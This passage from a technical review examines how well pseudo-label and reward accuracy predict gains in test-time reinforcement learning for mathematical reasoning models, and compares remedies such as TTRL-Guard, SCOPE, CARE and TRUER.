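The incorrect reward had a label accuracy of zero by design, and the coin-flip reward had a Youden index of zero. Replacing coin flips with true answers added only 7.7 points, and replacing them with majority votes added 5.7. An engineer who saw only the 27.1-point gain from majority voting would greatly overestimate how much the pseudo-labels contributed.

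Reward accuracy was no better at predicting performance. Rewarding rollouts at random with a probability of 0.1%, 30% or 70% produced similar gains, though at different speeds. If 30% of rollouts were correct, the reward accuracies in these runs would be 70%, 58% and 42%. When the probability was zero, the model did not change.

These gains are measured against the untrained model. Training on incorrect labels gave scores 5 points lower than training on true answers. This is compatible with the losses Zhu and Kang found when they used a model's own wrong answers as labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels in that experiment also lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is right, to below the untrained model's level for every $k$ above 1. A model's average single-answer score can therefore rise even as the model loses right answers that it used to find occasionally.

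The gains from uninformative rewards also depended on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with rewards based on true answers. Llama models gained little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently for Qwen models but rarely for the others.

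The effect of the rewards also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' knowledge cutoff, the rewards other than true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Explanations for the gains from random rewards

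Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code to work through a problem but doesn't run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share of responses with code to 90% would have added 8 points to overall accuracy, and raising it to 100% would have added 11.5. More frequent code reasoning can therefore account for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain. The rest must have come from higher accuracy within one or both kinds of response.

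#### Bias in the training algorithm

In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues offered hypotheses about why random rewards would strengthen a habit, including a bias in GRPO's clipping term, but left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 version, they present the clipping bias as the explanation. With a clipping limit of 0.2, clipping never restricts increases for a token with a probability of 0.9, because 1.2 times that probability is more than 1, but it does restrict decreases below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.1, clipping restricts changes in both directions, at 0.08 and 0.12. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so the net effect favours tokens the model already prefers.

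Clipping has an effect only if training makes several updates on the same batch, because the probability ratio starts at 1. By default, He et al. make one update per batch. If they kept that default for the 32 wrongly labelled questions, clipping cannot explain the gains there.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes the model more deterministic under random rewards but find that this is not enough to improve it. They attribute the improvement to the model's strength instead. If rewards are coin flips and seven of eight rollouts are correct, an average of 0.5 wrong responses per group are rewarded, compared with 3 if only two rollouts are correct. This explains why random rewards do less damage to a strong model. It is less clear why they should improve the model on average, since a coin flip is as likely to reward an incorrect response as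 a correct one.

#### Memorized answers and weak baselines

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions and answers were in the model's original training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This would explain how a model already trained on the answers could start with a low score and then improve without correct feedback. The small gains on AIME 2025 fit this account, as does a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which only correct rewards produced stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

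Some of the apparent improvement may also come from a low starting score. The format reward alone added 13.8 points, and Shao and colleagues found that even an irrelevant prompt could raise the untrained model's score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt, such as one that includes a few worked examples.

#### Evidence from newly generated problems

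In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems to avoid memorized answers. They compared true and random rewards on checkpoints saved at different stages of OLMo-2 7B's original training. An early checkpoint gained almost nothing from either. At the end of general pre-training, true rewards raised the score by 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. Soon after the model began a further stage of training on more task-focused data, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Contamination therefore cannot explain every gain from random rewards, and such gains are not confined to Qwen.

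However, the effect was unstable. Four of the eight runs at that checkpoint produced most of the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

Mao and colleagues then trained two neighbouring checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, so reward accuracy was the same for both. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6, but this difference depends on one run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and contributed 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The result with the later checkpoint's rollouts is stronger evidence that the starting model affects the outcome independently of the rewards.

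In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still raised the score from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but without it no score exceeded 23%. Selecting the best run requires the true answers, so the 68.5% isn't evidence of what an engineer without labels could achieve. They also accept that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

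The question remains open. Gupta and Joshi note that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are compatible, and in all of them the model makes better use of abilities it already has. A higher test score is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were accurate. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running the same training with uninformative rewards as a control, and testing several model families.

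### Accurate rewards without a learning signal

Even perfectly accurate rewards teach a model nothing from a question if its rollouts are all correct or all wrong, because the advantages are then zero. With a correct share of $c$ and 8 independent rollouts, the chance that true rewards produce no advantages is

$$c^8+(1-c)^8.$$

This is less than 1% when $c=0.5$, but 66% when $c=0.95$ and 92% when $c=0.99$. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct verifier, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

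With majority-vote rewards, label accuracy can be misleading because it includes questions on which all rollouts agree, and these produce no advantages. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in every rollout. Its rollouts disagree on the other 30, and the pseudo-label is right for 10 of them. Label accuracy is 80% overall but only about 33% on the 30 questions that produce advantages. Calculating label accuracy separately for questions with disagreement reveals the problem and needs no extra reference labels.

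Even when rollouts disagree, a more accurate reward may bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a model trained to check answers, is far more accurate than the Math-Verify library, but using it to assign rewards improved results by only 0.8 points. How a training method uses a signal can matter more than the signal's accuracy. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Weighting votes with it still beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but filtering answers with it made results worse.

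Large differences in accuracy predict performance better than small ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison of judges in which training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made the model worse, while training with judges of 92% or more improved it.

### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose using reward accuracy to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training on true answers. They train each candidate on majority votes and record its Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Models that reach this step later should gain more from the ordinary training. This would help engineers choose a base model without running the full training on every candidate.

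He et al. tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. To make the models collapse sooner, they used a separate update for each question. The models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. For comparison, they measured each model's gain on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO-17k with true rewards. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more. They report that the collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, which can be measured without training.

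The correlation rests on only seven models, and their collapse steps fall into two clusters, with three at 22 or below and four at 112 or above. If the method only separated the three models with the smallest gains from the other four, there would be a 1 in 35 chance of getting that result by luck. The correlation may also reflect differences between model families, since He and colleagues found Qwen models more stable than Llama models. The evidence is even weaker for choosing between similar models from one family, which engineers often have to do.

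#### The claimed saving

He and colleagues estimate that the method uses 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers. They assume about 7,000 tokens per response and 8 rollouts per question in both cases. At 32 questions per step, 662 steps use 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for seven passes through 17,000 questions. However, the paper's default is 64 questions per step. If the collapse runs used that setting, they needed 2.37 billion tokens, only 2.8 times fewer than training on true answers.

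The saving is also smallest for the most promising models. At 64 questions per step, the model that lasted 195 steps would have trained on 12,480 questions, nearly three quarters of a full pass. Some models may not collapse within one pass. For instance, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B run described earlier had no collapse step to compare.

#### The need for true labels

In the March 2026 version of the paper, He and colleagues list the Model Collapse Step as requiring no true labels. Training can run without them, but the paper's formula for reward accuracy compares every proxy reward with the true one, so engineers can't calculate the step, as defined, on questions without known answers.

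A small number of reference answers can be enough. Reward accuracy is never below label accuracy, so it can fall below 1% only if label accuracy does too. If all 300 pseudo-labels in a random sample are wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit for label accuracy is about 1%. The same 300 reference answers can be reused for every candidate and checkpoint, and a script can calculate reward accuracy on those questions directly.

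A label-free signal used in place of reward accuracy would need its own validation. A majority share near 100% would be a poor choice, because it occurs whether a model settles on correct or incorrect answers.

Reward accuracy below the 1% threshold does not always mean poor performance, either. On the 32 wrongly labelled questions, reward accuracy would have fallen below 1% once the majority share passed 99%, so the model would have counted as collapsed while its test scores were improving. The evidence supports using the Model Collapse Step only to compare models trained on thousands of questions.

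### Which inferences hold

Theory supports only a one-sided link between label accuracy and performance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* derives an upper limit on a model's loss after it trains on preferences built from majority votes. For questions with two possible answers, the limit is

$$R\le\widetilde R+\alpha+e^{-2N\gamma^2}+\mathcal G.$$

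Here $R$ is the loss on true preferences, $\widetilde R$ is the loss on the pseudo-labelled training data, and $\alpha$ is the share of questions whose most probable answer is wrong. $N$ is the number of rollouts, and $\gamma$ is the smallest distance between the probability of a correct rollout and one half. The last term, $\mathcal G$, covers the error from a limited training sample. Wrong labels raise the upper limit through $\alpha$, but a higher limit doesn't imply a higher loss, so the theorem is compatible with models that improve when trained on wrong labels.

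The experiments support stronger conclusions under the conditions in the table. Almost all the experiments test models with at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

| Observation | Reasonable inference | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy falls steadily during training | Test scores are likely to fall too | The training set has thousands of questions; runs on a few dozen can improve on wrong labels |
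| Label accuracy is high | Most updates favour correct answers | Accuracy is also high among questions on which rollouts disagree |
| The test score rises | The information in the rewards contributed | The gain exceeds those from random and format rewards, and appears on questions newer than the model |
| One reward is more accurate than another | It will train a better model | The difference is large, and both rewards are used in the same way |

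## Responding when the rewards become less accurate

A steady fall in label accuracy on a large training set is a good reason to act, even though accuracy predicts performance imperfectly. Engineers can first check the answer extractor and the grader, which takes minutes, and return to an earlier checkpoint, which only requires repeating some steps. If the fall is real and likely to recur, they can stop training, skip or down-weight some questions, improve the pseudo-labels, or buy true labels.

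### Check the grader, then go back

A software fault can look like a decline in the model. To test for one, engineers can save a graded batch of rollouts at step 0 and later grade it again with the current extractor and comparison program. Because the rollouts are the same, any change in the verdicts comes from the software.

The model may also have started writing its answers in a form that the grader rejects, so someone should read the labels that apparently went from right to wrong. In the audit schedule described earlier, 42 of 300 labels went from right to wrong and 15 went the other way, so measured accuracy fell by 9 points. If 20 of the 42 are correct answers in a new form, the real fall is 7 labels, or 2.3 points. As with any recheck of disagreements, someone should also reread a random sample of the other labels.

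If the fall in label accuracy is real, the run should return to the last checkpoint before it began. Further training is unlikely to repair the labels. Hwang and colleagues found that the answer never changed later on any of the settled questions they kept training on, and Lin and colleagues report that degraded questions rarely recover. These findings support going back, but they don't come from an experiment that compared it with continuing.

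The earlier checkpoint still has whatever wrong labels it had at the time, and training from it with the same settings will probably lead to the same decline, so something else has to change, such as the number of updates per batch or the choice of questions. If nothing can change, it is sensible to stop training and keep the earlier checkpoint.

A fall in reward accuracy alone doesn't justify going back. If label accuracy is steady and the share of correct answers is rising on wrongly labelled questions, the model is improving and training can continue.

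### Skip or down-weight questions

Training remained stable when Wang and colleagues masked every question with a wrong pseudo-label, but they needed the true answers to do so. A filter without labels has to guess which questions to leave out. TTRL-Guard, the method of Lin and colleagues, guesses from the majority share and the flip rate, which measures how often a question's pseudo-label changes. It intervenes in three ways:

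- It reduces the weight of unstable questions. The weight is one minus half the flip rate, multiplied by 0.7 if the flip rate is above 0.3 and the majority share above 0.6. A flip rate of 0.4 and a majority share of 0.7 give a weight of $0.8\times0.7=0.56$. Questions that have never been contested and have a high majority share get a smaller reduction.
- It protects minority answers. While the flip rate is above 0.3, any other answer with at least 8 votes earns a small reward in a second loss, which makes up at most 30% of the question's total.
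- It skips questions that were once contested and now have an average majority share above 0.5. Each is skipped with a probability of 0.7, up to a quarter of the questions per step.

Programmers should apply the weight to the loss, not the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels any factor the whole group shares, so rewards of 0 and 0.56 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues first define the weight as a factor on the reward, but their final objective also multiplies the loss by it, which does affect training.

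Under the formula, the weights rise as the flip rate declines, contrary to the abstract. Once the votes settle, the weight of a contested question returns to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. Skipping questions is then the main protection, but it also excludes those that have settled on the right answer. Even so, the full method reduced the share of degraded MATH-500 questions from 53.8% to 24.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 13.8% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

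*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes updating the model more cautiously on questions where another sample of rollouts might change the label. This addresses only sampling error, not cases where the model's most common answer is wrong. The method matched or beat the strongest competitor in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

#### Higher accuracy from fewer questions

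A filter can raise measured accuracy just by discarding hard questions, without improving the votes, as in the earlier coverage example. In the invented training set of 100 questions used to compare audit samples, dropping the 20 questions with a majority share below 40% raises label accuracy from 80% to 90%. But it also discards 8 correct labels on hard questions, and many of the remaining questions may have unanimous rollouts, which give advantages of zero.

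This complicates a result in *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model that alternates between solving questions and verifying solutions. After each majority vote, the model checks a sample of the solutions that reached the winning answer, and the question stays in training only if more than half of the verdicts are positive. The votes also train the verifier, with majority answers as correct examples and the rarest answers as incorrect ones.

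For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% with CoVerRL but stayed around 70% with TTRL. Pan and colleagues attribute the rise to better filtering, which suggests that the 88% covers only the questions that passed the filter. If the filter kept 80% of questions, label accuracy across all questions was between 70% and 90%, and the lower end is no better than TTRL's accuracy.

The test scores are separate evidence that the method helps. CoVerRL's first answers scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than TTRL's on average, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues emphasise larger gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points, but these include a second attempt after the model rejects its first answer.

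### Improve the pseudo-labels

Engineers can also keep every question and choose its label differently. SCOPE, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Majority Voting*, gives more weight to votes from confident responses. For example, two votes with a confidence of 1.6 each outweigh three with a confidence of 1.0 each. To calculate a response's confidence, SCOPE splits the response into steps at blank lines, averages the token confidence within each step, and averages the results over the steps.

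SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label. Each label comes from a weighted vote among responses drawn at random, with replacement, from the whole pool. When the vote is close, different subgroups can get different labels, so training can reward more than one answer. SCOPE automatically sets the subgroup size by balancing agreement with the labels against their variety.

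For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, label accuracy was 25.4% with TTRL and 30.7% with SCOPE. The paper reports this 5.3-point difference as a 20.81% improvement, which is relative to TTRL's accuracy. The average test score on four benchmarks rose from 36.95% to 41.36%.

The gains in label accuracy and AIME 2024 score seem to come mostly from different parts of the method. With all 64 responses in one group, label accuracy was already 29.6%, about four fifths of the way to SCOPE's figure, but the model scored only 16.67% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.48% for TTRL and 22.50% for SCOPE. More accurate labels therefore did little for the AIME score until subgroups also varied the rewards.

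In another paper titled *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues present self-reflective TTRL, which groups the responses by answer and summarises the reasoning of one representative response from each group. The model then compares the summaries and selects the most plausible answer as the label. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) gives a formula for this method in which the comparison does not use the number of votes. The model can therefore choose a correct answer with one vote over a wrong one with thirty, but it can also choose a wrong answer over a correct majority answer.

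Qwen3-8B improved from 29.1% to 55.8% on AIME 2024 with self-reflection, 9.1 points more than with TTRL. These test scores don't measure how many pseudo-labels were correct. Auditors also can no longer use the label-free lower bound on reward accuracy described earlier, because it assumes that the pseudo-label has at least as many votes as the correct answer.

*Self-Harmony* (2025) has the model rephrase each question and scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its support in the two versions, which favours answers with support in both. An answer with 60% support in one version and 10% in the other scores 0.17, while one with 30% and 40% scores 0.34. This can remove mistakes caused by a question's wording, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer in both versions.

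#### TTRL-Guard compared with SCOPE and CoVerRL

Lin and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same three models. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 27.6% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 43.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

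TTRL-Guard beat both SCOPE and CoVerRL in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. SCOPE did better with Llama on AMC (38.7% against 36.8%) and MATH-500 (61.7% against 57.3%), which gave it the higher average for that model. CoVerRL did better with Qwen2.5-7B on AMC (55.0% against 53.8%) and with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 (40.5% against 37.8%).

Two thirds of TTRL-Guard's advantage over TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B comes from AIME 2025, where its 8.5-point lead is equivalent to fewer than three of the 30 questions. On Qwen3-4B, it leads SCOPE by only 0.2 points. These results support using some protection against wrong majority answers, but they don't show which method is best.

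### Why average error rates cannot correct a wrong vote

If a grader makes random errors at known rates, the noise model of Cai and colleagues implies a simple correction:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

On average, the corrected reward equals the true one. With GRPO, however, applying the same correction to a whole group has no effect if $J$ is positive, because computing the advantages removes the correction's constant and factor. The correction matters only for algorithms that don't normalise rewards this way.

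Even then, the correction fails for majority-vote errors, which are not random. In the earlier example, one question had a correct pseudo-label and the other a wrong one. Across both, the FPR was 1/3 and $J$ was 0.42, so the correction changes rewards of 1 to 1.6 and rewards of 0 to −0.8. On the wrongly labelled question, the four rollouts that answered 5 now receive 1.6 and the two correct ones receive −0.8, so the update still goes the wrong way, with a larger difference between the rewards.

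The right value of $J$ for that question is −0.5, which would reverse the update. But engineers can know that $J$ is negative only if they already know that the label is wrong, in which case they could drop the question or replace the label.

### Buy the labels that would change the update most

CARE, the method that Wang and colleagues built on the Corrective Advantage Gap, buys true labels where it expects them to change a question's advantages most. For Qwen3-4B, each batch had 64 questions with 8 rollouts each. After a warm-up period, a step works as follows:

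1. CARE collects features of each question's rollouts, including the model's internal activations, the spread of answers, the share of readable answers and the response lengths.
2. The first classifier estimates the probability that the pseudo-label is right. The 16 questions with the highest probabilities keep their pseudo-labels, and CARE multiplies their advantages by that probability.
3. For the other 48, the second classifier predicts how many rollouts outside the majority are correct. Each possible number implies a known gap, so CARE can calculate the expected gap.
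4. CARE buys labels for the roughly 13 questions with the largest expected gaps, which is 20% of the batch, and uses them to set the rewards.
5. It drops the remaining 35 questions from the update.
6. The new labels help train both classifiers for later steps.

One question in the paper asks how many games a player called Ted lost. Two rollouts answered 3, two answered 4, one answered 6, one answered 10, and two had no readable answer. The pseudo-label was 3 and the true answer was 6, which gives a gap of 4.41. CARE has to estimate this gap before obtaining the true label. Suppose the second classifier gives a 50% chance that no rollout outside the majority is correct, a 40% chance that one is, and a 10% chance that two are. The expected gap is then $0.5\times2.83+0.4\times4.41+0.1\times4.62=3.64$.

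Unanimous groups have an expected gap of zero, so CARE gives them the lowest priority and leaves any shared mistake uncorrected.

The table compares CARE with TTRL, with random selection of the same number of labels, and with full supervision. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the logic scores are averages over puzzles of six sizes.

| Model and task | TTRL | Random 20% | CARE 20% | All true labels |
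|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 23.18% | 22.86% | 25.67% | 26.69% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 32.03% | 32.15% | 37.07% | 41.14% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 36.52% | 35.46% | 43.59% | 44.59% |
| Phi4-mini, mathematics | 26.32% | 26.23% | 30.07% | 30.06% |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 26.29% | 29.58% | 85.33% | 90.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 9.35% | 10.54% | 90.96% | 92.71% |

In mathematics, CARE closed 55% to 100% of the gap between TTRL and full supervision. Random selection with the same number of true labels brought almost no benefit.

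Choosing better labels explains only part of CARE's advantage. The random method kept training on every remaining pseudo-label, including the wrong ones, while CARE dropped more than half of its questions. When Wang and colleagues trained the competing methods only on the bought labels, those methods' mathematics results with Qwen3 consistently improved, and CARE beat most of them instead of all. Engineers who buy labels should therefore also stop training on doubtful pseudo-labels.

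The 20% budget is also large. Over two passes through 17,398 questions, it comes to up to 6,959 labels, or about 1,160 hours of expert time at ten minutes each. Wang and colleagues did not need this expert time because they used a dataset with known answers.

#### Spend labels on a corrector instead

*TRUER* uses a separate set of labelled questions to train a "rectifier", a model that scores solutions from 0 to 9. Its training emphasises wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. The rectifier then stays fixed while the main model trains. It checks the most frequent answer first, then the runner-up if the first is rejected. If neither passes, every rollout gets a reward of 0.

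For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, a 1.7-billion-parameter rectifier raised reward accuracy from 61.4% to 86.8%, but the test score rose only from 20.21% to 21.46%. Roughly 80% of the model's answers were wrong, so an all-zero reward would have been about 80% accurate. A 4-billion-parameter rectifier raised reward accuracy to just 88.3%, but the score reached 24.79%, about the same as with true rewards (24.69%). Reports of reward correction should therefore include the share of questions that still produce advantages. In an audit on MATH-500, TRUER kept 82.3% of them.

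### Reserve a second set of labels

Once audit labels guide training, researchers need the second, untouched set of labels described earlier. Labels collected with CARE, for instance, can't serve as an independent check. They cover questions whose pseudo-labels are probably wrong, so accuracy on them is too low to represent the whole training set. Weighting can't correct this, because some questions had no chance of selection. After the model trains on the true answers, its accuracy on the same questions will probably be too high.

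Before training starts, researchers should randomly split their labelled questions into a working set, which can guide decisions, and a reserved set. The reserved questions stay in the training data with their own pseudo-labels, and any label-free filter treats them like the rest, but researchers don't buy labels for them or use their answers to make decisions. With 300 reserved questions and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is 4.5 points.

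The researchers should decide in advance when to use the reserved set, ideally once at the end. If they change the run because of the result, the set is no longer independent of the run, and they will need new labels for the next independent check.

Even a careful study can tune a method on the questions used to test it. *TRUER* used 130 MATH-500 questions to develop the rectifier and the other 370 to train and evaluate the main model. It also tested the rectifier as a way to choose among finished answers, but selected the scoring rule by replaying results on the target questions. The gains of 0.17 to 6.67 points over majority voting therefore need to be confirmed on new questions.

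### Choosing a first action

In the table, "tested" means that experiments found a benefit from the action, mostly in mathematics and with models of at most 8 billion parameters. These experiments used the action throughout a run, rather than introducing it after an audit had found a fall in accuracy. "Inferred" means that the action follows from the arithmetic or from related findings.

| Pattern in the measurements | First action | Basis |
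|---|---|---|
| Saved rollouts get new verdicts, or many more answers are unreadable | Repair the grader or extractor and regrade earlier checkpoints | Inferred |
| Reward accuracy falls, label accuracy is steady and the correct share rises on wrongly labelled questions | Continue training | Inferred |
| Label accuracy falls by more than the audit's margin | Return to the last checkpoint before the fall, and stop there if nothing else can change | Inferred |
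| Labels often change when the vote is repeated | Make updates on those questions more cautious | Tested |
| Contested questions settle and their majority shares rise | Skip some of their updates, as TTRL-Guard does | Tested, but it also skips correct labels |
| Correct answers are present but lose the vote, and no labels are available | Try SCOPE or self-reflection | Tested on scores; the size of the gain varies |
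| Correct answers are present but lose the vote, and labels are affordable | Buy labels by expected gap and drop doubtful pseudo-labels | Tested |
| Wrongly labelled questions have no correct rollouts | Drop them or use easier questions | Inferred |
| Accuracy rises after filtering while coverage falls | Recalculate accuracy over every sampled question | Inferred |
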